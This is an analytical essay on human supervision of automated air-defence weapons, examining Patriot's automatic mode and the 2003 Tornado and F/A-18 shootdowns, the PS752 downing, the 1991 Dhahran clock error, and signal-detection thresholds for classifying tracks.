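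Cockpit modes can also change without pilot input, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset height. Researchers therefore widened their focus from single wrong inputs to *mode awareness*, the ability to follow what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to three sources: mistaking which mode is active, not understanding how that mode behaves, and failing to predict its behaviour. A larger on-screen label helps with the first problem but does little for someone who reads the label correctly and has forgotten what the mode does.

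### How Patriot came to run in automatic mode

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the designers of Patriot's automatic mode had adapted its engagement logic from Safeguard. Safeguard's crew gave one go-ahead, and the computer then ran most of the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for a system meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where the alternative to a mistaken shot might be losing a city.

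While Patriot was in development, some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be its normal operating mode. Studies that Hawley worked on supported the opposite view, at least for attacks by aircraft, because the algorithms were "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it initially issued guidance telling crews not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software, partly because it was already available and partly because crews might have needed it in a large Cold War attack.

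This changed after the Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles. In 1991, crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard several second-hand reports of near misses in which the system misjudged friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. After the war, the Army was confident in both Patriot and its automatic mode.

The war was weak evidence for that confidence. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. A congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that it had downed no more than four of 47. Even a perfect record would have shown only that Patriot could hit missiles. The 1984 guidance addressed the danger to aircraft, and the Army's only evidence about that danger was a few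 near misses and no accidents.

After the 1991 war, by Hawley's account, the Army chose to use Patriot in automatic mode. In a 1992 paper, Hawley applied existing research on automation to air defence and urged system and training developers to be careful with the mode, without effect. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes the culture that followed as one of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The report also describes the move from manual operation to supervision as gradual, with each upgrade adding some automation.

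### Hawley's all-or-none criticism

Hawley mainly criticises automatic mode for being "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. Additional settings could, for example, let a crew allow automatic fire only in the sector facing the enemy, only at tracks that two separate radars confirm, or only after a five-second countdown. Without such settings, a crew that distrusts automatic fire in one part of the sky has to give it up everywhere or watch every track and be ready to halt a shot. Aegis crews have more control because they can write conditions into the rules that permit automatic fire.

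In 2003, by Hawley's own account, batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles in particular, so the choice was not quite all or none. The Defense Science Board (2005), reviewing Patriot's performance in Iraq, adds that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, only missile defence and a right to defend themselves against missiles that home on radars. Like a weapons control status, this restriction to missiles protected a friendly aircraft from automatic fire only if the computer classified the aircraft correctly.

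More leverage points would also give a crew or headquarters more settings to lose track of, a problem that Hawley does not discuss. The cockpit research found that mode errors increase as designers add modes. Four independent on-off options give 16 possible configurations, and a headquarters that supervises five batteries would have to remember the configuration of each. The officer in the next case had far fewer configurations to remember.

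### The loss of a US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the British Tornado in late March 2003, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at any target before the next shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby, where they could not fire. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but according to Hawley, the system would engage nothing until someone returned a launcher to ready.

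*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Dallas television station whose reporter had travelled with one battalion, describes how the battalion's screens repeatedly showed missiles that did not exist before the invasion, and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers later said they had come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. An officer wrote daily reports about the problem for higher command.

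Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested a cause in MIT Technology Review. The batteries stood so close together that one might pick up signals from another's radar. The receiving battery's computer could then calculate false targets and associate them with real aircraft nearby.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk from a bombing mission. According to the official findings summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported White's aircraft to the battalion's command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre designated it as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the others look more credible. Riggs's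 unnamed sources add that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the second battery's position. That battery was near Karbala, where intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads.

The tactical director, the officer who ran the air battle from the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode and had a track that the computer classed as a ballistic missile, so the first available launcher engaged it. Two interceptors left the battery. According to Riggs, the crew could have called up data showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors had gone before anybody could check.

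White reported two flashes over the radio and tried to evade. His father said the missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The crew's radar screens showed the jet as a missile that had been destroyed, and Riggs describes soldiers celebrating.

The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it directly. Near the end of its flight, a PAC-3 turns on its seeker, a small radar in the nose. According to Hawley, the seekers searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and found the F/A-18 instead. Postol objected that a seeker should search only a limited area. He said the interceptors in both shootdowns had made large course corrections to reach the aircraft, which pointed to a fault in their homing as well. If Postol is right, an interceptor that was working properly might have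 hit nothing.

Accounts also differ on whether the track came from a real object. Hawley wrote in 2017 that radar interference had produced a false track, with no object behind it. According to the official summary, the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile, and Hawley's earlier accounts, the 2007 report and Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also describe a misclassified F/A-18. Under Postol's suggestion, a false target became attached to a real aircraft, which would reconcile the two versions. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the question may remain unresolved. In either case, automatic mode acted on a track that the computer had labelled a ballistic missile.

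### What the director meant and what the order did

The effect of the director's order depended on the state of the battery that received it.

| State of the battery | Effect of "Bring your launchers to ready" |
|---|---|
| Semi-automatic, with a missile track on the screen | The launchers become ready; the system proposes a shot and waits |
| Automatic, with no track that counts as a threat | The launchers become ready; nothing fires until such a track appears |
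| Automatic, with a missile track on the screen | The first available launcher fires |

According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare, and in semi-automatic mode the order to ready the launchers would have done only that. In simplified form, a battery in automatic mode fires when a track counts as a threat and a launcher is ready. Standby kept the launchers from being ready. At Karbala the battery was already in automatic mode and the track already counted as a threat, so readying a launcher made the battery fire.

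The safeguard had therefore turned a command for getting ready into a command to fire, without any change in its wording. The command was also a poor form of consent, because an officer who returns a launcher to ready agrees to more than an operator who approves a proposed shot at one particular track. The officer agrees to fire at whatever the system is waiting to shoot, and at anything that qualifies later.

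The commanders who introduced standby presumably knew that the batteries remained in automatic mode, since the measure would otherwise have had little purpose. Hawley writes that the director either did not know this or did not remember, in the heat of the moment, what returning the launchers to ready would cause. A display of each battery's mode in the command centre might have helped an officer who did not know the mode. An officer who knew it but had forgotten the consequence needed something closer to a warning that the order would launch missiles.

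The battery crew sat at the consoles and were best placed to know the mode. The public accounts do not record whether they expected the order to cause a launch or thought of questioning it. White knew about the Tornado and had written to his mother about avoiding Patriot batteries, but a pilot could not tell what mode a battery was in.

The director's lapse may not have been unusual. In *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper from September 2003, Douglas (2003) rated general knowledge of Patriot's initialisation data, and of how it affects the air battle, as "minimal". Crews load this data when they set up the system. The finding suggests that many soldiers operated a configuration they did not fully understand, though it does not concern the mode switch specifically.

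The account that the director meant only to prepare rests largely on the word of Hawley, who studied the shootdowns for the Army and is well placed to know. The official summary, as quoted by NBC News, partly supports this account. It says the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that two missiles then launched, in violation of the procedures for obtaining that status, and it mentions no separate order to fire. The Washington Post shortened this to an order to launch. But the summary also says that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they expected to fire within moments.

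### Mode error, false track or both

Patriot's automated engagement mode came under suspicion almost at once. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, expected investigators to look closely at it as a possible cause.

If Hawley is right about the director's intention, the order fits the definition of a mode error, because it suited semi-automatic mode and the batteries were in automatic. Unlike the textbook case, in which one person misreads one device, this error involved a chain of command, since the officer who gave the order was in the battalion's command centre and the mode was set at the batteries. If the director did mean to fire, there was no mode error, and the loss came entirely from the mistaken track.

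On Hawley's account, the launch required both the mode error and the mistaken track. Without the mode error, the track would only have produced a proposal on a screen. The order would not have caused a launch at that moment without a track that looked like a missile, but the batteries would have been ready to fire at the next one. If an inquiry blamed only the radar, the command would still be easy to misuse, and if it blamed only the officer, radars would still mistake aircraft for missiles.

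Semi-automatic mode would have prevented the launch that followed the order, since somebody would have had to approve the shot. There is some evidence that this pause would have helped save White. About 100 miles to the south, another battery in the same battalion saw the second F/A-18's track change from unknown to enemy missile. Riggs's sources say that its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The following day, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 missile tracks at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers distrusted the display and held fire.

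Both comparisons are imperfect. The southern battery was farther back and had more time. The crew near Karbala had only seconds to act. They saw a predicted impact on their own position and apparent confirmation from two other sources, and they had been trained to trust the system. By the next day they knew what could go wrong. Nobody had explicitly ordered the engagement. In semi-automatic mode the crew would probably have had to decide whether to fire, and they might easily have decided wrongly. The mode would still have improved White's chances, but it is hard to say by how much.

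### The case for automatic mode

Automatic mode is easiest to justify in a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive together. Bertuccelli's slides give rough times for the steps of a Patriot engagement: about 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the officer to verify and identify the object, and another 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. They put the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes.

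Suppose an enemy launches 20 such missiles at once and one officer approves the shots one by one, at the fastest rate of 10 seconds each. Detection, the approvals and the final launcher preparation take 20 + 200 + 20 = 240 seconds, so the last interceptor would leave the launcher about when the last missile landed. At 60 seconds each, the officer could approve only three shots in time. The crew could approve the missiles as a group, but then nobody would be judging individual tracks, and this would differ little in practice from automatic mode.

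Despite the criticism above, Hawley accepts this argument. An operator who insists on checking everything during a saturation attack can cause the defence to fail, just as one who checks nothing can endanger friendly aircraft. Near the end of Patriot's war in Iraq, after White's death, the Air Force imposed a strict form of consent. It controlled Patriot's engagements, and it withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its specific authorisation for each shot. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The rule did the defenders no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop.

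The record against missiles in 2003 was also good. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But nine missiles in a month is far from a saturation attack. The board concluded that a "largely automatic" protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for a sky with so many friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator control. It also expected later wars to be harder, with Patriot defending against missiles and aircraft at the same time. In such a war, operators would have reason to use automatic mode against the many missiles even though the friendly aircraft nearby would make it risky.

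One compromise is to stay in semi-automatic mode and switch to automatic when a large raid begins. This limits the time friendly aircraft are exposed to automatic fire. But operators then have to change modes at the busiest point of the battle, when some batteries may have switched before others and an officer in a distant command centre is least likely to remember which ones have.

### Modes since 2003

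The National Interest's *Fact* reports that commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes after the losses. Standby did not last as a safeguard, and the Army later gave Patriot a control called Weapon Safe. Armed Forces Journal describes it as having the same operational effect as standby "without the downside": operators must explicitly consent to engaging a track. This made consent a separate command from readying the launchers.

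Much less is public about how crews set their weapons today. Armed forces have good reason to keep these settings secret, because an attacker who knows that a battery waits for human approval can send more objects than its crew can approve. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot. It is unclear whether that restriction survived the Iranian missile and drone attacks of 2026, or which mode the batteries in the Gulf used against them.

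With drones, the case for automatic mode rests on their number and hardly at all on their speed. A propeller-driven attack drone of the kind that Iran and Russia use flies at roughly 50 metres a second, so it takes about 20 minutes to cover the 60 kilometres that a falling ballistic missile covers in 40 seconds. A crew has time to examine one drone, or ten, but Russia has sent hundreds at Ukraine in a single night. Automatic fire is also riskier against a slow, low track with no transponder than against an object falling from the edge of space, because the track may be a light aircraft or a friendly drone.

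## Classification and alert thresholds

Automatic fire endangers a light aircraft or a friendly drone only if the system first classifies its track as a threat, and the shots the system proposes in semi-automatic mode are based on the same classification. Both modes therefore depend heavily on the threshold, which is the amount of evidence the system needs before it labels a track a threat. Some thresholds are numbers in software, such as a minimum speed or angle of descent. Others exist only in an officer's judgement of when a track looks enough like a missile to shoot at.

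### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse thresholds. Engineers developed it for radar during and after the Second World War, and psychologists soon applied it to human observers. A track may or may not be a threat, and the system may or may not raise an alert, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| The track is a threat | Hit | Miss |
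| The track is harmless | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Signal detection theory separates *sensitivity*, which is how well the evidence distinguishes threats from everything else, from the choice of cut-off. A sharper radar or a second source of identification improves sensitivity, so it can both increase hits and reduce false alarms. Moving the cut-off reduces either missed threats or false alarms but increases the other.

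When threats are rare, even a sensitive system can give mostly false alerts. Suppose a system watches 1,000 tracks, of which 2 are missiles. It detects 99% of missiles and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. It will give about 2 true alerts (0.99 × 2) and 10 false ones (0.01 × 998). The system judges 99% of tracks correctly, but the chance that an alert is a missile is only about 17%. An officer who has heard that the system is "99% accurate" may treat an alert as nearly certain.

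Threats were even rarer over Iraq in 2003. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) cites the Defense Science Board's figure of 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy one. With more than 60 Patriot units watching 41,000 coalition flights, there were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even at an error rate of one in a million, three million observations would produce about three misclassifications.

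### Where to put the cut-off

The theory measures evidence by its *likelihood ratio*, *L*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the track is a threat than if it is harmless. If 60% of missiles dive steeply at a certain point and 2% of aircraft do, a steep dive has a likelihood ratio of 30.

Let *p* be the chance that a track is a real threat, before anyone looks at the evidence. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, each compared with making the right decision. Responding is the better choice when the expected cost of ignoring the track is larger than the expected cost of responding to it:

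*p* × *L* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Rearranging this gives the best cut-off:

*L* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*)

Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If 2 tracks in 1,000 are missiles, *p* is 0.002 and the cut-off is (0.998/0.002) × (1/10), or about 50, so the crew should respond only when the evidence strongly favours a missile. If intelligence then indicates a large raid and *p* rises to 0.2, the cut-off falls to (0.8/0.2) × (1/10) = 0.4. The crew should now respond even to a track that looks somewhat more like a harmless aircraft than a missile, because missiles are common and missing one is much worse than a false alarm.

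A crew that lowers its threshold when it expects an attack is therefore acting rationally if the expectation is right. To calculate the effect of a wrong expectation, we can extend the example by assuming that the system gives each track a score, the scores of missiles and of harmless objects follow two bell curves of equal width, and a cut-off of 1 produces the 99% and 1% rates above. The numbers below are per 1,000 tracks.

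| Cut-off | Quiet sky (2 missiles) | Raid (200 missiles) |
|---|---|---|
| 50, right for a quiet sky | 0.8 false alarms, 0.1 missiles missed | 0.6 false alarms, 14 missiles missed |
| 0.4, right for a raid | 17 false alarms, 0.01 missiles missed | 13 false alarms, 1 missile missed |

A crew that expects a raid on a quiet night will raise about 20 times as many false alarms as it should. The mistake is hard for the crew to notice, because each decision is correct for the value of *p* they believe. The expectation may have been right at first. If headquarters warns of an attack before dawn and the attack does not come, the alert threshold stays low until somebody cancels the warning.

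The relative weight given to the two errors matters as much as the expectation, and it is partly a moral judgement. An alert from the system in the first example has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.01 = 99. If missing a threat is ten times as bad as firing at something harmless, the cut-off is 50, so a crew that knows only that there is an alert should fire at every one, although five shots in six would be at something harmless. If the two errors were equally bad, the cut-off would be 499 and the crew should hold fire.

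People in different positions may also weigh the two errors differently. A missile crew that believes it is the target will expect a miss to mean its own death, while the harm from a false alarm falls on strangers in an aircraft. If the commander considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm and the crew treats it as ten times as bad, the crew's cut-off will be a fifth of the commander's. An intent gap can therefore arise even when both have the same information and the same estimate of *p*.

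Alerting and firing also need different thresholds. A false alert that someone checks takes a few seconds of attention. If that is a thousandth as bad as a miss, the best alert threshold in a quiet sky is about 0.5, a hundredth of the threshold for firing. A designer can sensibly set the alert threshold low and rely on the crew to check each alert. But if the crew fires whenever the system raises an alert, the low threshold becomes the threshold for firing, which the designer may never have intended.

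### RAF Tornado ZG710, March 2003

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was still 22 March by the clock the RAF used, so accounts give both dates. The main public source is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings.

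The aircraft, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. Its pilot and navigator had completed their checks, including a look at the IFF switches, and were following the published speeds and heights for the approach. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet when the missile struck, killing both instantly.

A US Army Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so a Patriot battery is a natural target. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

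The first of the eight contributory factors the board listed was the classification criteria. The computer classified a track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's profile met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. McCarthy suggests they were broad because the Army places Patriot units all over the world and needs them to recognise missiles with very different flight characteristics.

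In signal detection terms, the broad description increased hits against anti-radiation missiles, which Iraq did not have, and false alarms among the many aircraft in the sky. It also made a match weaker evidence of a missile. If a description fits 99% of anti-radiation missiles and 1% of descending jets, a match has a likelihood ratio of 99. If it fits the same share of missiles but 10% of descending jets, the ratio is about 10.

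The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence of a missile than it may have seemed. Missiles never answer, so silence is 1/*f* times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, where *f* is the share of friendly aircraft that fail to answer. Silence is 100 times as likely from a missile if one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer, but only 10 times as likely if one in 10 fails. According to McCarthy, the Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF, called Mode 4, had performed poorly in many training exercises and that no one had made a robust fix. The public accounts don't give a failure rate, so they don't show how strongly silence indicated a missile.

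The RAF board concluded that ZG710's IFF had a fault that the cockpit did not display, most likely in its power supply. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission. The battery could also have used Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely. Their absence may not have mattered much, because a power failure could have stopped Mode 1 replies as well.

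Procedures existed for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could not use them without knowing about the failure. The planners of the approach routes had not considered the locations or missile range of the Patriot batteries.

Another of the eight factors, "autonomous Patriot battery operation", means that the battery was working without a direct connection to its battalion headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace and probably had more difficulty obtaining the Mode 1 codes.

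The board thought a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working. On a shared picture, ZG710 would have appeared as an unidentified track flying an approved route beside an identified friend, which is strong evidence that it was not a missile. McCarthy similarly points out that, with no data link and no Mode 1 codes, the battery depended entirely on Mode 4 to identify friendly aircraft.

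The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove reports three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, but that may include the interceptor's flight and time before the crew began to consider a shot. In that minute, the crew could fire, dismiss the track, or wait for more evidence. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track once the Tornado's path changed.

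Waiting lets a real missile come closer, but it is worth the risk if more evidence is likely to change the decision and there will still be time to shoot. The crew's training discouraged waiting because it stressed firing early and trusting the system. It also focused on recognising generic threats and taught little about threats specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms.

The Cove reports that the battery was under a weapons tight order. If so, the order did not protect the Tornado, because its classification as an incoming missile made the track hostile.

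Sources differ on whether Patriot was in semi-automatic or automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence doesn't name the mode, but it writes that the crew launched the missile and had a minute to decide, which suggests semi-automatic. The Cove also treats the officer at the console as having authority to engage, and Kahn and colleagues write that operators in 2003 approved wrong engagements in semi-automatic mode. However, the Defense Science Board called Patriot's protocol largely automatic, and Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, suspected the automated mode.

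Hawley's statement that batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles in particular may reconcile these accounts. The battery could have been set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles while the crew decided whether to fire at anti-radiation missiles. No public document confirms that the battery that shot down ZG710 was set up this way. A person probably approved the shot, but with so little independent information that the decision rested largely on the computer's classification. The Cove cites a lesson from the US Army's own assessment that badly trained operators and extensive automation can add up to a "de-facto fully automated system".

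The two governments also emphasised different causes. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command traced the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. In a statement to Parliament, Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, cited the transponder too, but also the wide criteria and rules of engagement that were "not sufficiently robust" to protect a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

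The British list is more useful for preventing a repetition. With so many flights, some transponders were bound to fail, and a threshold that depends on working transponders will occasionally class a friendly aircraft as a missile. The US Navy F/A-18 lost less than two weeks later had also appeared on Patriot screens as a missile.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, January 2020

On 8 January 2020, an air defence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected the United States to strike back and had positioned missile units around the capital.

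The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by officials with access to classified information, collects Iranian commanders' statements about the night of the shootdown. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the Guards' aerospace force, said that units were on the highest level of alert, with "fingers hovering over buttons to fire". The air defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times and warned every unit. The operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and, according to Hajizadeh, had ten seconds to decide.

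The United States did not strike back that night, so the warnings were false, but a low cut-off was rational for anyone who believed them. The crew of USS Gettysburg was in a similar position in 2024 when it fired on friendly jets, believing that missiles were incoming. Tehran's airport, however, was still open, and nine airliners had left it since midnight. The military had raised its estimate of *p* without removing the harmless traffic that a lower cut-off endangers.

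The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range system that carries its radars and missiles on one vehicle. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) attributes the loss to a chain of four errors and argues that avoiding any one of them would have saved the aircraft. After moving the vehicle, the crew failed to realign the system with north, so every direction on its display was off by 107 degrees. The operator's message to the coordination centre did not get through. The operator then judged the target to be a threat and fired without the permission that the procedures required.

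According to the Iranian figures, the airliner was south-east of the launcher, at a bearing of 143 degrees, and flying north-west. Because of the first error, the operator saw a target to the south-west, at 250 degrees, flying north-east. This 107-degree difference made an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport look like an object approaching Tehran from roughly the direction of Iraq.

An object's direction is strong evidence of what it is. An object that rises from an airport is almost certainly an airliner, while one that comes from the side where the enemy is expected could well be a missile. The misalignment replaced the best evidence that the track was harmless with evidence that it was a threat, when the operator's threshold for treating it as one was already low. That threshold may have been reasonable for the direction on the screen, but it led to the wrong result because that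 direction was wrong.

The Iranian timeline fits poorly with Hajizadeh's claim of ten seconds. The operator detected the target at 6:13:56, tried to report it 25 seconds later, and fired 20 seconds after that. The total from detection to launch was 45 seconds, with a stated tolerance of about three seconds on each time. Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of that period. A second missile followed 30 seconds after the first, while the radar was still tracking the aircraft, so the operator had some more time to reconsider.

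Iran's final report of March 2021 kept the same explanation but put the misalignment at 105 degrees. Canada's Transportation Safety Board responded the next day in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021), which called the explanation plausible but unsupported by any evidence. The board objected that the report left out how the misalignment arose, what training the operator had, and why the required communication failed. It also disputed the Iranian investigators' decision to exclude military activities as outside their remit.

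The Government of Canada went further three months later. Its team accepted that a misalignment was likely and that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target, but it thought these errors should not have been enough. An error in the launcher's north alignment does not change a target's speed or whether it is climbing, and an airliner climbs after take-off, while a cruise missile normally stays low. The team acknowledged that it did not know how precisely this launcher displayed height.

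The airliner's transponder was working but may not have helped the launcher's crew identify the aircraft. Russian IFF equipment can use a different radio band from civilian transponders, and the team could not establish whether this launcher had IFF at all. Identification therefore depended on information from elsewhere. Iran's main precaution for departures from Tehran was to require military clearance before engine start, and flight 752 received it at 5.55, 17 minutes before take-off. There is no evidence that anyone passed this on to the launcher's crew.

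Even with a list of cleared departures, the operator would have looked for an airliner in the south-east and found none, while an unexplained target appeared in the south-west. A crew that connected the missing airliner with the unexplained target could have worked out the misalignment, but 45 seconds is a short time to do so.

Canada's main objection is that commanders had many chances to discover the error beforehand. Eight airliners had left after Iran launched its missiles. A misaligned launcher would have shown each of them in the wrong place. The team thought the operator had very likely discussed some of these departures with the next level of command, which should have known the aircraft's true positions.

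Iran answers that the misalignment arose only when the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 4.54, and that the system then stayed on standby until five minutes before flight 752 took off. The team found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert would stand idle for over an hour. It also noted that such a short move does not normally require a new alignment.

The standby claim would at least explain why the four airliners that left during that hour were unharmed. If the launcher was operating throughout, as the team believed, something else must have protected them. This was most likely the link to the coordination centre, which may have worked for the earlier flights and failed for flight 752. The team found no sign of jamming and thought an overloaded network was more likely. The launcher's recordings might settle the question, but Iran has not released them. Canada had its own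 interests in the dispute, having lost 55 citizens, and its team had no access to the launcher, the crew or the crash site.

If the Iranian account of the alignment is right, the case is an intent gap under the test used here, because a setting inside the system contributed to the wrong judgement. The alignment does not explain why the operator fired without permission. The rule requiring permission was meant to keep the decision from resting on one person's threshold alone, and it failed.

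### The clock at Dhahran, February 1991

Errors inside a system can also cause it to miss real threats, as the clock error did in the Patriot battery at Dhahran on 25 February 1991. The Scud that the battery failed to engage killed 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 people.

*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditing office, GAO, explains how the Patriot system confirmed a target. The radar first searched a wide area of sky. When it found an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then looked only inside a small area around that point, called the *range gate*. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and could engage it.

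The gate is a distance threshold, and the system discards any object that strays too far from the predicted path. A narrow gate reduces false alarms by excluding clutter and unrelated objects, but it works only if the prediction is accurate.

The prediction depended on the system's clock, which counted time in tenths of a second. The computer's 24-bit registers cut short the binary value of a tenth, so the clock lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error was about 0.34 seconds, and GAO calculated how far this moved the gate.

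| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a target moving at 2,000 metres a second (687/0.3433). Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour (1,676 metres a second), which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its own width, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so at either speed the shift was about five times as large as the system could tolerate.

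The Army had the information to foresee this. On 11 February, the office in charge of Patriot received Israeli data showing a shift of 20% after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it reaches 50% after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to calculate this 20-hour limit because they assumed that other users did not run the system continuously for eight hours or more. The designers had expected Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place.

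Officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, but a crew that did not know the limit had little reason to switch off its defences during a war. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

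Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, attributes it to a deeper separation between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. In his view, specialists did not prioritize the correction because they discounted the possibility that crews would run the computer for so long. The two explanations are compatible, since a wartime transport system can usually make room for something its users know is urgent. A message that gave 20 hours as the limit would also have made the delay much less dangerous.

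In signal detection terms, the clock's growing error destroyed the system's sensitivity to Scuds, although nobody had changed a cut-off. A crew that expected an attack and was ready to fire on weak evidence would have done no better, because the system discarded the evidence before it could propose a shot. This left no confirmed track on the display for the crew to accept or question. A wider gate could have compensated, but after 100 hours it would have had to be about five times as wide, and it would have let in more clutter.

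## What the operator sees

The crew at Dhahran had no track to assess. When a track does appear, someone has to work out what it is. Psychologists call a person's understanding of such a scene *situation awareness*. The usual definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: noticing the relevant things nearby, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next. An air defence officer might notice an unidentified track 30 kilometres away, understand that it is a friendly jet with a dead transponder, and predict that it will turn towards its carrier and land.

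The supervisor of an air defence weapon usually sits in a closed shelter or a windowless room and relies on the system's picture of the sky. If that picture is wrong, an officer can notice everything on the screen, reason about it correctly and still be wrong about what is in the air. The picture was faulty on USS Gettysburg in 2024. On USS Vincennes in 1988 it was mostly right, but the crew misread it.

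### How the picture and the sky come apart

| What happens | What the operator sees | What may be true |
|---|---|---|
| No IFF reply arrives | An unidentified track | A friendly aircraft has a broken transponder, or the ship's own IFF equipment has failed |
| A data link drops out | Fewer friendly symbols, or old positions | Friendly aircraft are still flying nearby |
| Two radars report one aircraft in slightly different places | Two tracks | There is only one aircraft |
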